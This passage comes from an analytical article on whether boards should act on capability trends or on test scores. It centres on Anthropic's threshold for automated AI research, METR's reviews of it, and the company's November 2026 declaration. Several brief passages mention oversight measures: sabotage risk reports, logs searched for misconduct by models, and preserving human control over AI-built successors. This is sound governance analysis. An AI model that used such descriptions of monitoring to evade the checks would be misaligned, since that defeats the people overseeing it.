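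A range can also be too narrow without any bad intent. OpenAI calculates its published 95% ranges by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems, and warns that they can be too narrow because this method leaves out some of the variation between problems. The method works worst when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, every resample also contains ten failures, so the calculated range is 0% to 0% even though the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

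Switching to the central estimate would not remove the temptation to adjust the analysis to delay action. METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time ranged from 2.9 to 6.5 months, depending on the year the trend line started. For a threshold three doublings away, the central estimate of the lead time could therefore be from about 9 to 20 months. An executive could delay the work far longer by choosing a convenient starting year than by leaving out one source of error. Under either rule, the board should commit to a method before the results arrive and have someone outside management check that the company followed it.

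A company can honestly narrow the range by measuring better, but it gains from doing so only under the upper-bound rule. Suppose it halves its errors in both the current horizon and the doubling time by timing more long tasks and retesting older models. At the same 10% risk of being late, it could then start work two months later, when the central lead time was 10.7 months instead of 12.7. If the range also includes uncertainty about changes in the trend, which more testing can't reduce, the gain is closer to six weeks. Better tests might also show that the threshold is closer than the company thought, which directors would want to know.

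### Acting in stages

A board can reduce the burden of acting on early alarms by attaching a smaller response to them. Anthropic's May 2025 policy included such a checkpoint for AI research, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its stronger security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint, and would then begin testing for the full threshold. Because the checkpoint is stated in hours, it is easy to plot on a trend.

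When Anthropic later found it hard to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, it again chose a limited response. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its current policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, might be sensible for automated research, but does not set any.

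Google has gone further by adding "tracked" capability levels below some of its critical ones. Flynn, King and Dragan say in an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. Google applies safeguards in proportion to the risk at each level. So far the tracked levels cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks, where its alerts have gone off.

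A company can also divide the safeguards programme into stages. Suppose the first three of the nine months are spent on design, recruitment and harder tests, at $1 million a month, and the expensive building work comes afterwards. The board can approve the first stage now and decide on the rest at its next quarterly meeting without delaying the safeguards. If new results show by then that progress has slowed, the board can postpone the building work, having spent $3 million.

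## Has a company acted on a trend rather than a test score?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. This is the clearest public case of a company relying on a trend when no single model's results were enough. The trend showed what the company's tests could not, but it did so late, and outsiders can't check the forecast behind the declaration.

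### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, then twice changed how it would decide whether it had met the threshold.

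Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April 2, gives two ways to meet it. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications, though it acknowledged some changes of substance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, made the second route harder:

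| Part of the test | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Same |
| Compared with | "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions" | That rate, and also "the fastest rate of extended progress" Anthropic has seen without such contributions, over at least three model generations |
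| Cause | Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling | Same |
| Outlook | Continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" | Continuing it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

The second comparison matters if progress without AI's help would be slowing down. Suppose a company's models used to gain 16 points a year on some index, and would now gain only 8 without AI because good ideas have become harder to find. With AI's help, they still gain 16. Under the April wording, the company would be at double the expected rate even though its rate of progress had not changed. Under the July wording, it would need to gain 32 points a year. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might stay steady.

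The July version is easier to plot because one of its two comparisons is with a rate the company has observed. It took effect only a week before July 15, the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report. The board approves such changes under the policy, so directors could have asked whether the new wording would change the report's conclusion. The wording probably didn't change it, since Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up in August was below two.

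### The bend in April

To measure its pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws largely on internal benchmarks. It divides the series at a chosen date and compares the slopes on either side:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

A ratio of two means that progress has doubled in speed. For Claude Mythos Preview, which jumped above the trend in April, Anthropic gave a range of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it put the break. The 4.3 comes from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the last major model before the jump. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope then rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4.

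The same jump in scores can give very different ratios depending on where the break is placed, as an invented example shows. Suppose models have been gaining 16 points a year, and a new one arrives two months after its predecessor and scores 8 points higher. A line through just those two models rises 48 points a year, a ratio of 3. If the break is placed ten months earlier and the models in between were on trend, the line rises about 21 points a year, a ratio of 1.3.

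Anthropic's range included two, the threshold value, so the slope couldn't show whether the threshold had been met. The company based its decision on what had caused the gains. It attributed those it could identify to human research, done when only earlier and weaker models were available to help. Without a substantial contribution from AI, even a ratio of 4.3 would not have met the threshold.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested other explanations for the jump that had little to do with automated research. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been behind on the index and caught up. The company might also have spent unusually heavily on training, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. That would have brought future progress forward without making it faster. Only a gain in researchers' productivity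 would have been evidence that the threshold was getting closer.

Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely if it means AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.

Even a real fourfold gain in productivity might not double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, with threefold growth in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra adds that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing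 power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the labour needed is four to nine times the normal amount, rising to perhaps ten times as the easier discoveries run out. A fourfold gain is therefore at the bottom of the range, and a survey showing that researchers are twice as productive does not show that the company is near the threshold.

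### Two risk reports

A staff survey had already been a weak point in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with its conclusion, but thought its evidence was inadequate. The survey, which covered how staff used the model, was small and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

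METR found a more important gap in Anthropic's argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The second way to meet the company's threshold concerns that possibility. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. Later evidence reassured it, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR recommended larger surveys and more leading indicators.

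By August, tests of individual models had become less useful. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the second report. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

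A critic whom wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint about one of Anthropic's system cards. The critic said the card contained very little evidence against an imminent speed-up, because every research test was close to saturation.

The public version of the August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

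METR was right about this. A gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the error in any of these estimates, and a reader who saw only "less than two" could have thought the figure was 1.3. The central estimate and the company's admission that it might be above the threshold would have been more useful to directors.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

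### METR's estimate in November

METR published a second paper the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

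Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Each compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
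| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The 95% range covers only the error in each model's score. Taken at face value, it implies close to an even chance that the true ratio was above two. The second row is more worrying for using the index as a trigger, because those estimates depend partly on METR's assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

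METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic had met the threshold. The July wording requires double the fastest extended progress, so an unusually slow earlier period is the wrong baseline.

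The arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which Epoch AI linked to an earlier acceleration, can't easily explain this one, because those models arrived during METR's earlier period. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, out of a total increase to 1.9 times. The policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess is well above that level, although Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

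Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models made that argument hard to defend. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. On Epoch AI's public index, the company's progress up to June looked ordinary, so an outside reference series would have falsely reassured Anthropic's directors.

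The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### Three versions of a stock-market filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and it had to tell investors about material risks. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it twice. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions:

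- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- On November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed the sentence about current models.

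In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers, which is one route to the threshold. It did not think the model had met the threshold by the other route either, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that the system card and the filing can both be right, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

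It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. By the time the scores show that the pace of progress has doubled, the company has been progressing at that pace for a while. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

But the November 10 filing was a poor forecast by the standards of a board report. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and it gave no probability or range. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to find the declaration in a share prospectus.

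A majority of a US company's directors must sign a registration statement, so Anthropic's board was at least formally a party to the declaration, although the company's policy does not require the board to approve such a finding. A company selling shares also has mixed motives, because disclosing a risk protects it against later lawsuits, while telling investors that AI is speeding up its research may make the shares more attractive. Neither motive makes the finding wrong, but directors could reasonably have asked someone outside management to check it.

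### What followed

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research projects at this threshold. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for signs of security threats or misconduct by people or models. It will assess its models' alignment systematically and improve its own search for ways around its safeguards until it outperforms outside bug hunters. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand the most capable states, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. In the November 10 filing, the company wrote that it was still assessing the data and its implications.

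Some of the policy's firmer commitments may not have applied. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met but maintained that its newest model had not crossed it, so under a literal reading of the policy, the declaration did not trigger the review. If a company can meet a threshold through its overall trend, the commitments tied to that threshold should also apply to the company as a whole.

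The threshold did not require a pause either. Anthropic's commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead could hardly apply, since GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the company's best public model on Epoch AI's index.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

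The declaration may have led to the delay, but this is not established. The timing fits, and the delay's aims match the policy, which calls for better security and alignment work at this threshold. The 14-day wait also directly slows the process the threshold concerns, in which each model helps to build the next. But Amodei had been calling on the industry to slow down since September, before Anthropic made the declaration, so the company might have delayed training anyway.

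Anthropic had made a related statement in its November 2 amendment. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the company had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

### Did the trend give earlier warning than the tests?

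The trend gave earlier warning than the tests, mainly because the tests had stopped working. The index showed a possible doubling in April, four months before Anthropic reported that its task-based tests had saturated. By August, those tests could not distinguish a model that was slightly useful for research from one that was transforming it. They also measured one model at a time, while the threshold concerns the pace of a whole company.

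The warning still came late. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met 13 months later. METR considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15, 2026. If so, the declaration came almost four months late, even though it was based on expectations.

When a threshold depends on the speed of progress, some delay in detecting a change is unavoidable. If Anthropic's old pace of 15.7 points a year doubled, scores would rise by about 1.3 extra points a month. After two months, the extra gain would be 2.6 points, about the size of the error in a recent model's score. A single unusual model can also score six points above the trend, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on Epoch AI's index, and a doubled pace would take between four and five months to produce a gap that large. A company therefore needs about half a year of results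 to tell a doubled pace from one unusually good model.

Anthropic could have shortened the delay by acting on the high end of its range, which in April was 4.3, more than twice what the threshold requires. Its view that people had produced the gains was a fair reason not to declare the threshold met, but a weaker reason to delay preparations, since the next model could help with research in ways its predecessors had not. Directors who saw the range in April could have asked how long the logging and security projects would take, and approved the first stage.

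Other leading indicators might have helped, but the most direct ones are unreliable. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to double progress, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. More concretely, one researcher told METR that setting up a test of a new idea could once take up to two days, so researchers skipped some experiments, but that they now ran many more with AI's help. A company could count such experiments every month and would see a change before it showed up in a finished model's scores. It would still have to check whether the extra experiments led to better models.

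The threshold's first route, the replacement of all research staff, allows an ordinary lead time. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Anthropic's directors could compare these dates with the time the security projects need.

### Critics and defenders

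The strongest criticism is that Anthropic kept too much secret. METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter most because Anthropic based its declaration partly on what it expected from those models. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

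Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence of some redactions, since publishing ways to speed up progress could undermine safety. It is less convincing for a forecast alone, such as the next model's expected index score with a range around it, because publishing that would reveal little about method and would let outsiders check the forecast later.

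METR's independence had limits too, most of which it disclosed itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it publicly disagreed with the company about how to describe the August estimate.

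Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also credits the company with disclosing problems in August that it could have kept quiet.

Even so, Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted evidence and supports a proposal to subpoena it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Four days before the declaration, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, went further than METR had and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

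Almost all the evidence comes from well-specified tasks that software can grade, so the speed-up may be smaller for open-ended work. This seriously limits predictions of how AI will affect the wider economy. It matters less for this threshold, which Anthropic defined in terms of overall capabilities and measures largely with benchmarks.

Anthropic's directors can test the declaration against the company's own index, even if the public can't. The best model should gain about 8 points in six months at the old pace, or about 16 at double that pace. If, allowing for the training delay, the gain by mid-2027 is closer to 8, Anthropic expected too much from its future models.
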